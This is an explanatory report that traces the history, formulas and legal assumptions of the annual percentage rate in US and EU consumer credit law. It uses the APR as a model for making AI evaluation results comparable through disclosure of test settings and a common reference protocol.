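# The annual percentage rate as a model for comparable reporting of AI evaluation results

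## What problem does a compulsory common figure solve?

The annual percentage rate (APR) is the yearly cost of a loan, written as one percentage that includes interest and the other charges the law lists. Lenders in the United States and the European Union must calculate it by a method the law prescribes, so that borrowers can compare loans with different fees and repayment schedules. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also publish results from tests of what their models can do and how safely they behave. They largely choose the test conditions themselves, so two published scores often cannot be compared. Whether the credit rule is a useful model for AI depends first on what the rule specifies.

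### One loan, three prices

Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays $1,060 in 12 equal monthly payments of $88.33. The lender can correctly state the cost as $60, as "6%" (because $60 is 6% of the original $1,000), or as an APR of about 10.9%, calculated by the US method.

The 6% and 10.9% rates differ because the borrower repays the loan monthly. The borrower owes the full $1,000 only during the first month. The debt then falls with each payment, to about $921 in the second month and about $88 in the last. The average debt over the year is roughly $550, and $60 is 10.9% of $550. A rate of 6% would be right for someone who kept the whole $1,000 for a year and paid everything back at the end.

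Senator William Proxmire, sponsor of the bill that became the US Truth in Lending Act, used this same loan in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *The Truth-in-Lending Bill* (1967). He reasoned that the borrower has, on average, the use of only half the money, and put the rate at slightly less than 12%. Half is a little too low, because the first repayment comes only after a month. Even the bill's supporters evidently had trouble with the arithmetic. In the July debate, printed in the Record as *Truth-in-Lending Act* (1967), Proxmire scaled the loan down to $100 with a $6 charge and called the rate both "nearly 12 percent" and "approximately 11 percent" in the same speech. The *Annual Percentage Rate Tables*, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued for lenders to use under the Act, put the rate between 10.75% and 11%. For 12 monthly payments, those rates correspond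 to charges of $5.92 and $6.06 per $100.

The cost of a loan depends on interest, fees and compounding. Interest is the price of using money over time, usually a percentage of what the borrower still owes. Fees are other charges, such as those for checking the borrower's credit record or processing the papers. Compounding is interest on unpaid interest. A rate of 1% a month comes to 12% a year without compounding, but about 12.7% if each month's unpaid interest is added to the debt. The reference entry *Annual Percentage Rate (APR)* points out that a lender who can choose the compounding period can misrepresent the rate.

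Fees let lenders understate the cost of a loan even further. Proxmire compared lenders who added them separately to a grocer who advertises a loaf for 3 cents and, in the fine print, charges 2 cents for the wrapper, 5 for distribution, 7 for processing and 4 for handling. On the $1,000 loan, a $20 investigation fee spread over the same 12 payments raises the APR to about 14.5%, but a lender who leaves the fee out of the quote can still call it a 6% loan.

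A common rate therefore needs a common list of charges. US law calls the costs that count the "finance charge", and EU law calls them the "total cost of the credit to the consumer". The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, in Lawplayer's online copy, includes interest, commissions, taxes and other fees that the borrower has to pay, plus insurance if the credit depends on buying it. The lists have gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Truth in Lending Act* (2024) notes that the US calculation excludes some unavoidable fees, such as application or membership fees. Lenders who follow the same list still produce comparable rates, at least for the charges on it.

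Neither the dollar charge nor the rate is enough alone, as a few variations on the loan show. The rates below follow from the Federal Reserve's tables.

| Loan of $1,000 | Total charge | APR |
|---|---|---|
| 12 monthly payments | $60 | about 10.9% |
| 12 monthly payments, with a $20 fee added | $80 | about 14.5% |
| 6 monthly payments | $60 | about 20.3% |
| 24 monthly payments | $107.50 | 10.0% |

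Borrowers need both the dollar charge and the rate to compare these loans. The six-month and twelve-month loans both cost $60, but the six-month loan has a higher rate because the money is repaid in half the time. The two-year loan has the lowest APR but costs the most dollars. Proxmire's bill called for both figures. He likened the rate to the price of milk per quart, but a shopper also needs to know the size of the bottle.

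Before the federal law, different lenders quoted different kinds of figure, as Mors (1965) described in *Methods of Computing and Quoting Finance Charges*. Credit unions generally quoted a monthly rate on the balance still owed. Banks generally quoted a rate on the original sum, and many of them deducted the charge in advance, so a borrower who signed for $1,000 at "6%" received $940 (an APR of about 11.6%). Laws on instalment sales generally made shops state the charge in dollars but did not require an effective annual rate. Some of this variation suited lenders, but much of it also came from state laws, which set price ceilings in one convention for small-loan companies and in another for shops. A lender could therefore mislead a customer while complying with the statute. In the July debate Proxmire cited a survey of 800 families who had guessed the rate on their own debts. Their average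 guess was 8%, and the actual rate was 23%.

### One model, two scores

An evaluation is a test of an AI model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as repair faulty software. A safety evaluation measures whether it behaves safely, such as by refusing to help with a crime. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

Suppose a developer tests a model on a benchmark of 100 programming problems, allowing one attempt at each and no tools, and the model solves 40. The developer then retests the same model on the same problems, but gives it ten attempts at each, a large computing budget, and the ability to run its own code and look up documentation. The model now solves 75 of the problems at least once. The developer can truthfully publish either 40% or 75%. If a rival publishes 60% for another model and gives no details, nobody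 can tell which model is better at programming.

The two runs differed in elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. The choices that make up this effort are called the elicitation setting. They include the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget, any extra training before the test, and the scaffold. The scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a task in several steps.

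The number of attempts alone can matter a great deal, and here the arithmetic is simple. Researchers write pass@1 for the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k for the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a certain problem, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For a problem that it can never solve, the chance stays at zero. How far pass@10 lies above pass@1 therefore depends on how many problems fall somewhere in between, and that varies with the model and the benchmark. (How much real scores move with the settings is a question for measurement.)

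Published results often omit the details a reader would need to allow for any of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had given 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. A benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to the test either. A score of 0.994 reported for OpenAI's model GPT-5 "on MATH" was actually for MATH-500, one of a family of tests.

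The audit also compared scores from different organisations. Among the groups of results that allowed a comparison, 51.9% showed differences above the audit's 5% threshold, though differences in settings may not explain every gap. Few comparisons were possible, because only one organisation had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

For both lenders before 1968 and AI developers now, the convention for reporting a number is chosen by the seller or by somebody writing rules for that kind of seller. Buyers therefore can't compare the numbers even when they are all honest, and dishonesty makes this worse. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of nineteenth-century chemists, who had not agreed on atomic weights and wrote conflicting formulas for the same compound until a congress at Karlsruhe established common standards.

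### Disclosure, a common setting and a single number

People who call for "standardised reporting" may want developers to disclose the settings behind each score, to all use a common test setting, or to report a single number. The APR rule requires all three for loans, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

Disclosure lets a developer test in any way it likes but requires it to say how. Reuel and colleagues propose cards of this type, which they describe as a permissive standard that is useful even when some fields stay empty. Disclosure helps readers see that 40% and 75% came from different tests, but it does not give them a comparable score.

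Anyone who knows how much a borrower received, and the date and size of every payment, can calculate the APR, whatever rate the lender advertised. Full disclosure would therefore be enough in principle, and the law spares the borrower the arithmetic. But a reader who knows that an AI model scored 75% with ten attempts and tools cannot work out what it would have scored with one attempt and no tools, so someone has to run the test again. If the developer published the result of every attempt, a reader could correct for the number of attempts, but not for the tools.

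Results from different developers would be easier to compare if every developer had to report under the same published elicitation setting and scoring method, which this report calls a reference protocol. Dhar and colleagues propose part of this. They ask developers to give every benchmark score under at least one shared prompting method, and suggest zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains no worked examples. Developers could add results under other methods. Their sample card for OLMo 2, an openly available model, illustrates why full disclosure alone would not make results comparable. The card gives the prompting method for each of nine capability benchmarks, but only three have a zero-shot score. The other six have only scores from prompts with 3 to 15 worked examples. A rival model tested only zero-shot could therefore be compared with OLMo 2 on just three of the nine benchmarks,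 even if both developers disclosed everything. Requiring a zero-shot score on every benchmark would still specify only the prompting method, leaving tools, number of attempts and computing budget open.

Combining scores into one number is a separate step from standardizing how they are measured. Developers could report twenty benchmark scores under one reference protocol without ever combining them, and anyone can average twenty scores that came from twenty different settings, though the average won't show that the settings differed. Composite scores for AI models already exist, among them the Artificial Analysis Index, which Reuel and colleagues list as an example. To build one, somebody has to decide how many points of mathematics are worth a point of programming. Credit charges are easier to combine, because interest and fees are all sums of money and fall due on known dates. Even so,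 making the APR the official measure took a legal decision. According to *The Long History of Truth in Lending*, lenders and policymakers once argued heatedly over the design of disclosure rules, and each faction claimed that its own version was the truth.

### Who reads the figures

The APR is mainly for borrowers who want to know which offer is cheaper. The standard information form in the EU directive, again in Lawplayer's copy, has this line beside the rate: "The APR is there to help you compare different offers." Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

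AI results have a more varied readership. Reuel and colleagues mention people who decide whether to deploy a model, regulators who assess it and researchers who make claims about what models can do. Members of the public also see the scores, mostly in announcements and news reports. These readers have different questions, which need different test settings to answer. A company that wants software to answer customers' letters needs to know how well the model does on a first attempt at an ordinary price. A regulator who worries that a model could help somebody build a weapon has to assume a patient user with good tools and many attempts, so a single-attempt score would be falsely reassuring. Researchers tracking progress over several years care more that the setting stays the same than which setting it is. In the invented case above, 40% is the better figure for the company and 75% for the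 regulator, so whoever writes a reference protocol with only one setting has to decide which of them to serve.

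## How did one rate become compulsory, and who objected?

American lenders and reformers argued for half a century over how to state the cost of a loan before Congress made the APR compulsory in 1968. The legal historian Anne Fleming traces the dispute in *The Long History of Truth in Lending*. Nearly everyone involved agreed that borrowers should know the cost, but each kind of lender tended to defend the figure that suited its business.

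### Fifty years of rival figures

In the 1910s most states capped interest at 6% or 7% a year, which was too low to cover the cost of lending small sums. A group of small lenders formed a trade association in 1916 and negotiated a model law with the Russell Sage Foundation, a charity that had studied loan sharks. States that adopted this Uniform Small Loan Law let licensed lenders charge far more, usually up to 3.5% a month, but told them how to disclose it. The lenders wanted to keep quoting interest and fees separately. One of them explained that 2% plus a fee of a dollar or two "sounds better" than 3.5% or 4% a month, even if it brings in more. The Foundation insisted on a single monthly rate that included every fee and applied to the balance still owed. It wanted borrowers to notice that these loans were expensive, not to help them shop around, since almost every licensed lender charged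 the legal maximum.

Morris Plan banks, which lent to ordinary people who could find co-signers, advertised 6%, the legal limit in many states. On a $100 loan they might deduct $6 of interest and a $2 fee, so the customer received $92 and paid back $100 in instalments over the year. The banks treated the instalments as a separate purchase of stock certificates, so on paper the customer had the whole loan for the full year. Even on that basis, paying $8 for a year's use of $92 is a rate of 8.7%, not 6%. Fleming counts the instalments as repayments, takes the average debt as $46 and puts the cost at over 17%. The method Congress later chose would give about 15.7%.

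A Foundation official complained in 1917 that the real rate on Morris Plan loans was over 19%. A Morris Plan banker replied that the loan and the certificates were separate transactions, and that the fee was an expense to the borrower but not interest. He pointed out that the Foundation did not object to the cost of the loans, "but only the mode of stating it".

The American Bankers Association joined the dispute in the 1940s. It called the Foundation's monthly rate deceptive because a borrower could not tell from it how many dollars the loan would cost. A banker also objected that the public took 3% a month to mean 3% a year. Both objections have some merit, whatever the bankers' motives. The licensed lenders had motives too, because the rate they were required to state made them look expensive and they wanted their competitors to face the same requirement.

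Shops quoted an "add-on" rate, such as $6 a year for each $100 of the price. Courts treated this charge as part of the price of the goods, so the interest caps did not apply to it. A shop could call its credit free and charge everybody $106 for a $100 article. In the 1930s a federal consumer board, whose members included the economist Paul Douglas, tried and failed to write the Foundation's method into the codes of conduct for retailers. In 1939 the Federal Trade Commission made car dealers stop advertising a "six percent plan", but it had no power to prescribe another figure.

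*Truth in Lending* (Drain, 1970) reprinted an example of what this meant for a man buying a $2,500 car. The last column of the table gives the rates calculated by the method Congress later adopted, assuming equal monthly payments.

| Source of credit | Price as quoted | APR |
|---|---|---|
| Car dealer, 30 months | $6 per $100 per year | about 11.1% |
| Bank, 24 months | 6% a year, deducted in advance | about 12.6% |
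| Small-loan company, 36 months | 2% a month on the first $500, five-sixths of 1% on the rest | about 14.6% |
| Credit union | 1% a month, less an uncertain yearly dividend | 12% before the dividend |

The dealer and the bank both quoted a figure of 6, but the bank's loan cost more. The credit union might have been the cheapest of the four, depending on a dividend that nobody could know in advance.

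### Douglas's bill and its opponents

By 1960 the campaign for a common rate had nearly stopped. The Foundation had closed its lending division in 1946, and consumer groups cared more about false advertising and shoddy goods. Douglas, by then a senator from Illinois, revived the idea largely on his own. His four-page Consumer Credit Labeling Bill required lenders to state the total charge in dollars and as "simple annual interest". No US jurisdiction then required the interest figure. Douglas later renamed the second figure the annual percentage rate, and the bill became the Truth in Lending bill.

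Retailers, banks and loan companies opposed the annual rate, though most accepted a duty to state the cost in dollars. They said their customers thought and budgeted in dollars, not percentages. A banking witness warned that publishing an annual rate might raise doubts about whether a loan exceeded a state's interest cap. Senator Wallace Bennett of Utah, a former president of the retailers' national association, argued that shops might move the cost of credit into the price of the goods.

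Bennett also objected that the rate was hard to calculate. He asked experts for the annual rate on a $20 car battery sold with a $2 credit charge and repaid over two months. Their answers ranged from 118.9% to 129.5%, and the calculation reportedly took at least 25 minutes. In the 1967 debate, printed in the Congressional Record, he added that such a rate looks outrageous even though $2 may be a reasonable price for getting to work that morning. Even when calculated correctly, an annual rate makes a fixed charge on a small, short loan look large.

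Douglas answered with hearings around the country, where witnesses described how lenders and shops had cheated them. According to Fleming, these stories won public sympathy but were weak evidence for the bill, because many concerned fraud or sellers who had broken existing law by disclosing no price at all. Bennett said 90% of the cases involved violations of existing law. He had a lawyer draft questions to make the witnesses admit that knowing the dollar charge would have deterred them just as well as knowing the rate.

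### When does a revolving loan begin?

The hardest dispute was over revolving credit, such as a department store account on which customers buy and repay as they like. Stores typically charged 1.5% a month on the unpaid balance. Douglas's bill would have made them multiply that rate by 12 and state 18% a year. Retailers replied that the figure was false, because customers were charged nothing for the first month or two.

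One opponent suggested renaming the bill "Lies in Lending". The annual rate on a store account depends on when the loan is counted as starting. Suppose a customer buys goods for $100, pays no charge for the first month and $1.50 for the second, and then settles the account. The rate is 9% a year if the loan starts at the purchase and lasts two months, but 18% if it starts when charges begin and lasts one. The timing of purchases and payments could also push the rate above 18%, as a Harvard Business School professor told the committee.

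Proxmire, who took over the bill after Douglas lost his seat in 1966, defended the 18%. In the July 1967 debate he argued that customers decide whether to borrow when the free period ends, because they choose only then between paying the store's charge and finding the money elsewhere. On that view the free month is not part of the loan. His argument is a good one if the rate is meant for shoppers comparing lenders, but a store that wanted to know what its credit business earned would have good reason to count from the purchase.

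Proxmire still gave way. The Senate committee exempted ordinary revolving accounts from the annual rate and let stores state a monthly one. It kept the annual rate for revolving plans that worked like instalment loans, because otherwise a department store could quote 1.5% a month for credit on a television while a small shop had to quote 18% a year for the same credit. Other concessions exempted instalment sales and loans with a charge below $10, first mortgages, and loans above $25,000. Lenders who used rate tables could state a rate that was off by up to 8% of the true rate, or nearly one percentage point if the true rate was 12%. Until 1972, lenders could also write "$12 per hundred" instead of "12%", in case stating a percentage caused trouble under state interest caps.

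These concessions persuaded Bennett to support the bill. The committee's membership had also shifted in the bill's favour. Massachusetts had passed a similar law without disrupting its credit market, and the Department of Defense had begun to require an annual rate on loans to servicemen. According to Drain, the Senate passed the bill by 92 votes to 0.

The House of Representatives then reversed many of the Senate's concessions. The conference report on the two versions, the House's *Consumer Credit Protection Act* (1968), restored the annual rate for revolving credit, calculated as the monthly rate times 12. A store that thought 18% unfair could also publish the average return it earned on its accounts. The exemption for small charges shrank to $5 on credit of up to $75 and $7.50 on larger amounts, which still covered Bennett's battery. The Act covered first mortgages again, but lenders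 did not have to state the total charge over the life of a home-purchase mortgage. The dollars-per-hundred option now ended a year earlier, in January 1971. The Truth in Lending Act became law in May 1968, and lenders had to comply from 1 July 1969.

### A new purpose for the same figure

The bill's stated purpose changed more than its contents did. In 1960 the preamble attributed "excessive use of credit" to borrowers' ignorance of its cost. Douglas wanted to prevent deception and warn people off expensive debt, and he saw disclosure as a complement to the states' interest caps, much as the Russell Sage Foundation had. In 1963, after a statement from the President's economic advisers, he changed "excessive" to "untimely". Proxmire's 1967 version listed competition between lenders as a main purpose, and the final Act was meant to let consumers compare credit terms more readily.

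A rate needs to be more precise to help borrowers compare loans than to warn them about high charges. Douglas told a banker in 1961 that he did not expect great accuracy. He wanted borrowers to know that they were paying 12% and not 6%, and was happy for lenders to round to a whole number. Such rounding is good enough for a warning, but a borrower choosing between loans at 11.6% and 12.4% would see 12% for both. The final Act let lenders round to the nearest quarter of a percentage point on ordinary loans with equal instalments, although it kept the Senate's looser tolerance for rate tables.

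Congress did not intend competition to replace state caps on interest rates. It rejected Representative Leonor Sullivan's proposal for a federal cap of 18%, but it left the state caps in place and declared that the APR did not count as "interest" under them. The caps weakened later for other reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court let national banks apply their home state's cap to customers nationwide, and in 1980 Congress overrode state caps on first mortgages and gave state banks a similar freedom. Disclosure thus became the main control on the price of most credit, though Fleming stresses that its designers had not intended it for that role.

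### Europe required the rate before agreeing on a formula

In Britain, the Crowther Committee, a government inquiry into consumer credit, recommended in 1971 that lenders disclose a true annual rate, and Parliament passed the Consumer Credit Act in 1974. The British drafts also influenced work in Brussels. *Consumer Credit in the European Union* (Diez Guardia, 2002) describes how the European Commission had been preparing papers on instalment sales since 1965 and issued draft articles for discussion in 1974, once it could read the first drafts of the British bill. The Commission made a formal proposal in 1979, and member states negotiated until December 1986, when they adopted a directive.

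That first directive, *Council Directive 87/102/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1987), required lenders to state an annual percentage rate in credit agreements and in advertisements that mentioned the cost of credit. But it left the calculation to the "existing methods of the Member States", and national law decided which charges counted. A country with no established method could require lenders to state only the total cost. A French rate and a German rate were therefore not necessarily comparable.

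*Council Directive 90/88/EEC* (1990) introduced a common formula. Countries whose laws already allowed another formula could keep it for three years from January 1993. In 1996 Germany, France and Finland were still using their own. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/7/EC* (1998) ended the exception, and according to Diez Guardia the deadline for every member state was 20 April 2000. States had to bring the duty to disclose into force by January 1990, about ten years before a single formula became binding everywhere.

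Diez Guardia attributes the delay to the difficulty of the negotiations. Governments could easily agree that borrowers should be told a rate, because each could keep the rate it had. Agreeing on a formula meant that some countries had to change their laws and their lenders had to restate their prices, probably with no benefit to borrowers who never looked for loans abroad.

Even then, countries differed in how they read the 1990 directive's list of charges to leave out. British lenders, for instance, could omit all life insurance premiums, while many other countries counted insurance that the lender required. In the directive's worked examples, leaving out one administrative charge lowers the rate from 16.9% to 12.9%. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) warned that differences in national lists could change the result by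 "ten, twenty or more percent". That proposal led to the 2008 directive, which gave all member states one definition of the total cost to use with the formula. The 2023 directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, kept both the definition and the formula.

### What settled it

Nobody proved the bankers or the retailers wrong. There were at least seven ways to compute a "simple" annual rate on a falling balance, according to an analysis printed with the 1967 Senate debate, and they gave similar answers. The committee chose the one that specialists considered most accurate. Congress also kept the dollar figure the bankers had wanted and put the annual rate beside it. European legislators chose a formula that compounds, so the $1,000 loan repaid in 12 payments of $88.33 has a rate of about 10.9% in the United States and about 11.5% in the EU. Both figures are correct, and borrowers can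 use either to compare loans as long as all the lenders use the same formula.

AI developers' disagreements over the right test setting therefore don't by themselves rule out a common one. But the credit dispute was easier to settle by law than it looked, because the Foundation and the Morris Plan banks agreed on every payment the customer made.

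## How is the annual percentage rate calculated, and what does the law assume?

Two people can agree on every payment in a loan contract and still state different rates, as the Morris Plan bankers and their critics did. The laws that resolved this have four parts: a list of the charges that count, a formula, a set of default assumptions, and a limit on the error allowed in the stated rate. A default assumption is a value the law sets for something unknown when the rate is calculated, such as how long a customer will use an overdraft. In the EU, the formula and most of the assumptions are in an annex to the 2023 consumer credit directive. In the US, the rules are in Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act and which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains. The United Kingdom has kept the EU formula and nearly the same assumptions in the rulebook of its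 regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

### Which charges count

The EU list includes nearly every compulsory cost the lender knows about. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Directive 2008/48/EC (Consumer Credit Directive)* (2012), written for the previous directive, give examples such as brokers' fees, the charge for examining an application, membership fees and postage. These costs count whether the borrower pays them to the lender or to someone else. Insurance counts even if the borrower needs it only to get the advertised terms.

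The Commission's guidelines exclude notaries' fees, charges for early repayment and penalties for late payment from the rate. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 30* (2023) also excludes any charge that a cash buyer would have to pay too, such as the fee for registering a car. The rate omits the cost of running a bank account if the account is optional and the contract shows its price separately. Under the FCA's *CONC App 1.2 Total charge for credit rules for other agreements*, lenders can't subtract cashback or rewards from the cost.

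The US list is shorter and leaves out the application and membership fees that the Commission counts. The difference is larger for credit cards. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.14* explains that the US rate for a card is the rate for one period multiplied by the number of periods in a year, so it includes no fees.

The FCA's *CONC 3* (2026), a consultation paper on credit advertising, has an example of how much this can matter. One British card charges 29.4% interest a year and a £650 annual fee, and its advertised APR is 688.5%. The interest rate equals about 2.17% a month, so the US method would put the same card at about 26%.

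Neither 688.5% nor 26% is useful to every cardholder. Many people with such cards pay off the balance every month and regard the fee as the price of airport lounges and travel insurance, so the 688.5% figure is irrelevant to them. But the 26% figure leaves out the £650 fee, which people who borrow on the card also have to pay, and lenders have taken advantage of omissions like this.

### The EU equation

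Both formulas rest on the idea of present value. At a rate of 10% a year, £110 due in one year has a present value of £100, because £100 earning 10% would grow to £110 by then. The APR is the rate at which everything the borrower receives and everything the borrower pays have the same present value. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Annex III* (2023) puts this as an equation:

Σ Cₖ (1 + X)^(−tₖ) = Σ Dₗ (1 + X)^(−sₗ)

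The left side adds up the drawdowns, which are the sums the borrower takes, and the right side adds up the payments.

- X is the APR, as a decimal (0.115 for 11.5%).
- k is the number of a drawdown, from 1 to m, where m is the last one.
- Cₖ is the amount of drawdown k.
- tₖ is the time in years from the first drawdown to drawdown k, so t₁ is zero.
- l is the number of a payment, from 1 to m′, where m′ is the last one.
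- Dₗ is the amount of payment l, whether it repays the loan or covers a charge.
- sₗ is the time in years from the first drawdown to payment l.

Once the amounts and dates are filled in, X is the only unknown. The lender's method of calculating interest does not enter the equation. As the European Commission points out, the directive leaves lenders free to charge simple or compound interest, by the day or by the month; it regulates only how they report the result.

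The calculation also needs a convention for dates. A year has 365 days (366 in a leap year), 52 weeks or 12 equal months of 30.41666 days each. If a customer borrows on 12 January 2012 and pays on 15 March, the lender counts back two months from the payment and then three days, which makes 2/12 + 3/365 of a year. Without such a rule, the Commission says, one lender might treat "one month and one day" as 29 days and another as 32, and their rates would differ for no good reason.

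Now take a loan of £100 for 30 days on which the borrower repays £124. The FCA uses this case because £24 is the most interest that its price cap, 0.8% a day, allows on such a loan. There is one drawdown of £100 at time zero and one payment of £124 after 30/365 of a year, so the equation becomes:

100 = 124 × (1 + X)^(−30/365)

1 + X = 1.24^(365/30) ≈ 13.70

X is about 12.70, so the APR is about 1,270%. This is what the debt would cost if it grew by 24% every 30 days and the borrower paid nothing until the end of the year, when the £100 would have become about £1,370.

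An APR this high is very sensitive to the length of the loan. If the contract gave the borrower 60 days for the same £24, the APR would fall to about 270%. Even changing "30 days" to "one month" in the contract would lower it to about 1,221%, because the directive's equal months are each ten hours longer than 30 days.

### The US method

The CFPB's *Appendix J to Part 1026*, the part of Regulation Z that contains the formula, calls its approach the actuarial method. It divides the loan into unit-periods. The unit-period is normally the interval between payments that occurs most often, which for most loans is a month. At the end of each one, the lender adds the charge for that period to the unpaid balance and subtracts the payment. The right rate is the one that brings the balance to exactly zero with the last payment. The APR is that rate times the number of unit-periods in a year. The general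 equation is close to the European one:

Σ Aₖ / [(1 + eₖi)(1 + i)^qₖ] = Σ Pⱼ / [(1 + fⱼi)(1 + i)^tⱼ]

APR (in percent) = 100 × w × i

Aₖ is the amount of advance k, and Pⱼ is the amount of payment j. The sums run over all advances and payments. The rate per unit-period is i, as a decimal, and w is the number of unit-periods in a year. An advance comes q whole unit-periods plus a fraction e after the start of the loan, and a payment comes t whole unit-periods plus a fraction f after the start. For example, if a lender advances $6,000 on 10 February 1978 and the first monthly payment falls on 1 April, t is 1 (March) and f is 19/30 (the 19 days from 10 February to 1 March). With 36 payments of $200, the APR is 11.82%.

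Usually nobody can solve for i directly, so lenders find it by trial. The Federal Reserve's 1980 text of the same rule shows how, with a loan of $1,000 repaid in 36 monthly payments of $33.61:

1. Guess an APR of 12.5%. At that rate the payments are worth $1,004.67 today, which is more than $1,000, so the guess is too low.
2. Try 12.6%. The payments are now worth $1,003.24.
3. Draw a straight line through these two results and see where it reaches $1,000. The answer is 12.82%.
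4. Start again from the new figure, and repeat until the second decimal stops changing. It settles at 12.83%.

Regulation Z allows a second method, the United States Rule, under which unpaid interest does not earn interest. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.22*, the two methods give the same rate when payments are equally spaced.

For a loan with a single payment, the unit-period is the loan's term, but no longer than a year. The 30-day loan therefore has one unit-period, with a rate of 24%. A year contains 365/30 such periods, so the APR is 24% × 365/30, or 292%. This is the yearly rate for a borrower who pays the £24 charge every 30 days and renews the loan, so the charge never grows.

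The same loan thus has an APR of 292% under the American method, which multiplies the periodic rate by the number of periods in a year, and 1,270% under the European method, which compounds it. The difference is small for ordinary loans, as the first two rows below show, but grows quickly as the rate rises.

| Loan | US APR | EU APR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, repaid in 12 monthly payments of 88.33 | 10.9% | 11.5% |
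| 1,000, repaid in 36 monthly payments of 33.61 | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| 100, repaid as 124 after 30 days | 292% | about 1,270% |
| Monthly payments, interest of 1% a month | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| One payment after a year, interest of 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.4% |

A borrower can compare two US rates or two EU rates, but not a US rate with an EU rate. The formulas can also disagree about which loan is cheaper. In the last two rows of the table, the loan with monthly payments has a lower US rate than the single-payment loan but a higher EU rate. The EU ranking is probably better, because the monthly borrower pays interest earlier in the year, and the US formula doesn't account for that when it multiplies by 12. Borrowers usually compare loans with the same payment interval, and the formulas always rank those in the same order.

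### What the law assumes about unknowns

Calculating the APR takes few assumptions for an instalment loan, because the contract sets every amount and date, but more for a credit card, because the contract specifies almost nothing about what the customer will do. The FCA rulebook says the assumptions keep the calculation consistent, so that borrowers can compare offers, and apply only "where necessary". For every loan, the lender assumes that both sides will keep to the contract until it ends and that any variable rate will stay at its present level. A borrower who pays late, or whose rate goes up, will pay more than the APR suggests.

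The table lists the main EU assumptions and which way each tends to push the rate.

| Unknown | EU assumption | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| How much the customer will draw, and when | The full amount, at once | Understates the cost of a fixed fee if the customer draws less |
| Length of open-ended credit, such as a card | One year, with capital repaid in equal monthly amounts | Overstates the cost of a one-off fee if the customer takes longer |
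| Length of an overdraft | Three months, fully drawn | Overstates the cost of a one-off fee if the overdraft lasts longer |
| Credit limit | €1,500 | Overstates the cost of a fixed fee if the real limit is higher |
| Which of several temporary or limited rates will apply | The highest, for the whole term | Overstates |
| Date of a repayment | The earliest the contract allows | Overstates |
| Amount of a repayment | The lowest the contract allows | Often understates |
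| Date of a one-off charge | The day of the contract | Overstates |
| How the customer will draw the money | The most common way, at its highest price | Understates for customers who use a dearer way |

Most of the assumptions tend to produce a high APR, and the drafters seem to have intended this. The European Commission notes that several of them produce the "highest possible APR", and it calls the treatment of introductory offers a "worst case scenario". Suppose an open-ended credit line costs 1% for two years and then a market rate plus 1%, and the market rate is now 2.1%. The lender must calculate the APR as if the customer paid 3.1% from the first day. Similarly, nine introductory months at 0% don't lower a card's APR. Lenders may count a benefit only when it is certain and they can put a figure on it, so a low first-year rate does lower the APR on a loan with a known amount and fixed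 dates, where the borrower is certain to get that rate.

Some of the law's assumptions help the lender by lowering the APR. If the contract lets customers decide how much to repay each month, the Commission chose to assume the lowest repayment. Assuming that they repay nearly everything at once would give the highest APR, but the Commission rejected that as unrealistic. Assuming that the customer draws the full amount also helps the lender, because it spreads a fixed fee over as much debt as possible.

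Most of the £650 card's advertised APR of 688.5% comes from a default credit limit. The UK rule sets the limit at £1,200 if the lender does not yet know it. The imaginary customer draws £1,200 on the first day, pays the £650 fee at once, and then repays £100 a month plus interest. Putting those payments into the equation gives exactly 688.5%. With a limit of £5,000 and everything else the same, the APR would be about 72%, even though a real customer would pay the same fee and the same interest rate.

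Different default assumptions for different products also cause trouble. For example, €1,500 of credit with a one-off €30 fee and no interest has an APR of about 3.8% as a credit card, but about 8.4% as an overdraft of unknown length, because the law assumes that the overdraft lasts three months. The Commission's guidelines keep this assumption even if the lender knows that the overdraft will probably last longer. Customers can therefore compare one overdraft with another, but should be careful about comparing an overdraft with a card.

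The lender has to disclose the assumptions as well as the rate before the customer signs. Piraeus Bank's *Overall APR Example* gives an overdraft rate of 13.38%, based on €1,500 fully drawn for three months. A reader can at least see that the bank used the legal defaults rather than a forecast about its customers.

US law needs fewer assumptions, mainly because it leaves fees out of the card rate. The EU rate includes fees, so the law has to assume a balance and a term for a hypothetical customer. One US rule, though, is as cautious as the European ones. A lender that charges the same add-on rate (a yearly percentage of the original sum) on all loans of up to 60 months may state a single APR for all of them, but it must be the highest. In the CFPB's example, an add-on rate of 10% gives an APR of 14.94% for a three-month loan, 18.18% for 21 months and 17.27% for 60 months, so the lender has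 to state 18.18% for every loan.

Because credit products change, Article 30 of the EU directive lets the Commission add or amend assumptions when the existing ones no longer produce a uniform result or no longer suit the market. The Commission had already added some to the previous directive in 2011. It cannot use this power to change the formula, which would require a new directive.

### How far off the rate may be

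In the US, the stated APR may differ from the exact one by up to 1/8 of a percentage point in either direction. If the exact rate is 10⅛%, the lender may state anything from 10% to 10¼%. This tolerance matches the Act's original rounding to the nearest quarter of a point, because correct rounding to a quarter never changes the rate by more than an eighth. The Federal Reserve's *Supplement I to Regulation Z* (1969) also set quarter-point rounding as the minimum accuracy. *15 USC 1606*, the statute behind the regulation, still contains both the one-eighth tolerance and the quarter-point rounding.

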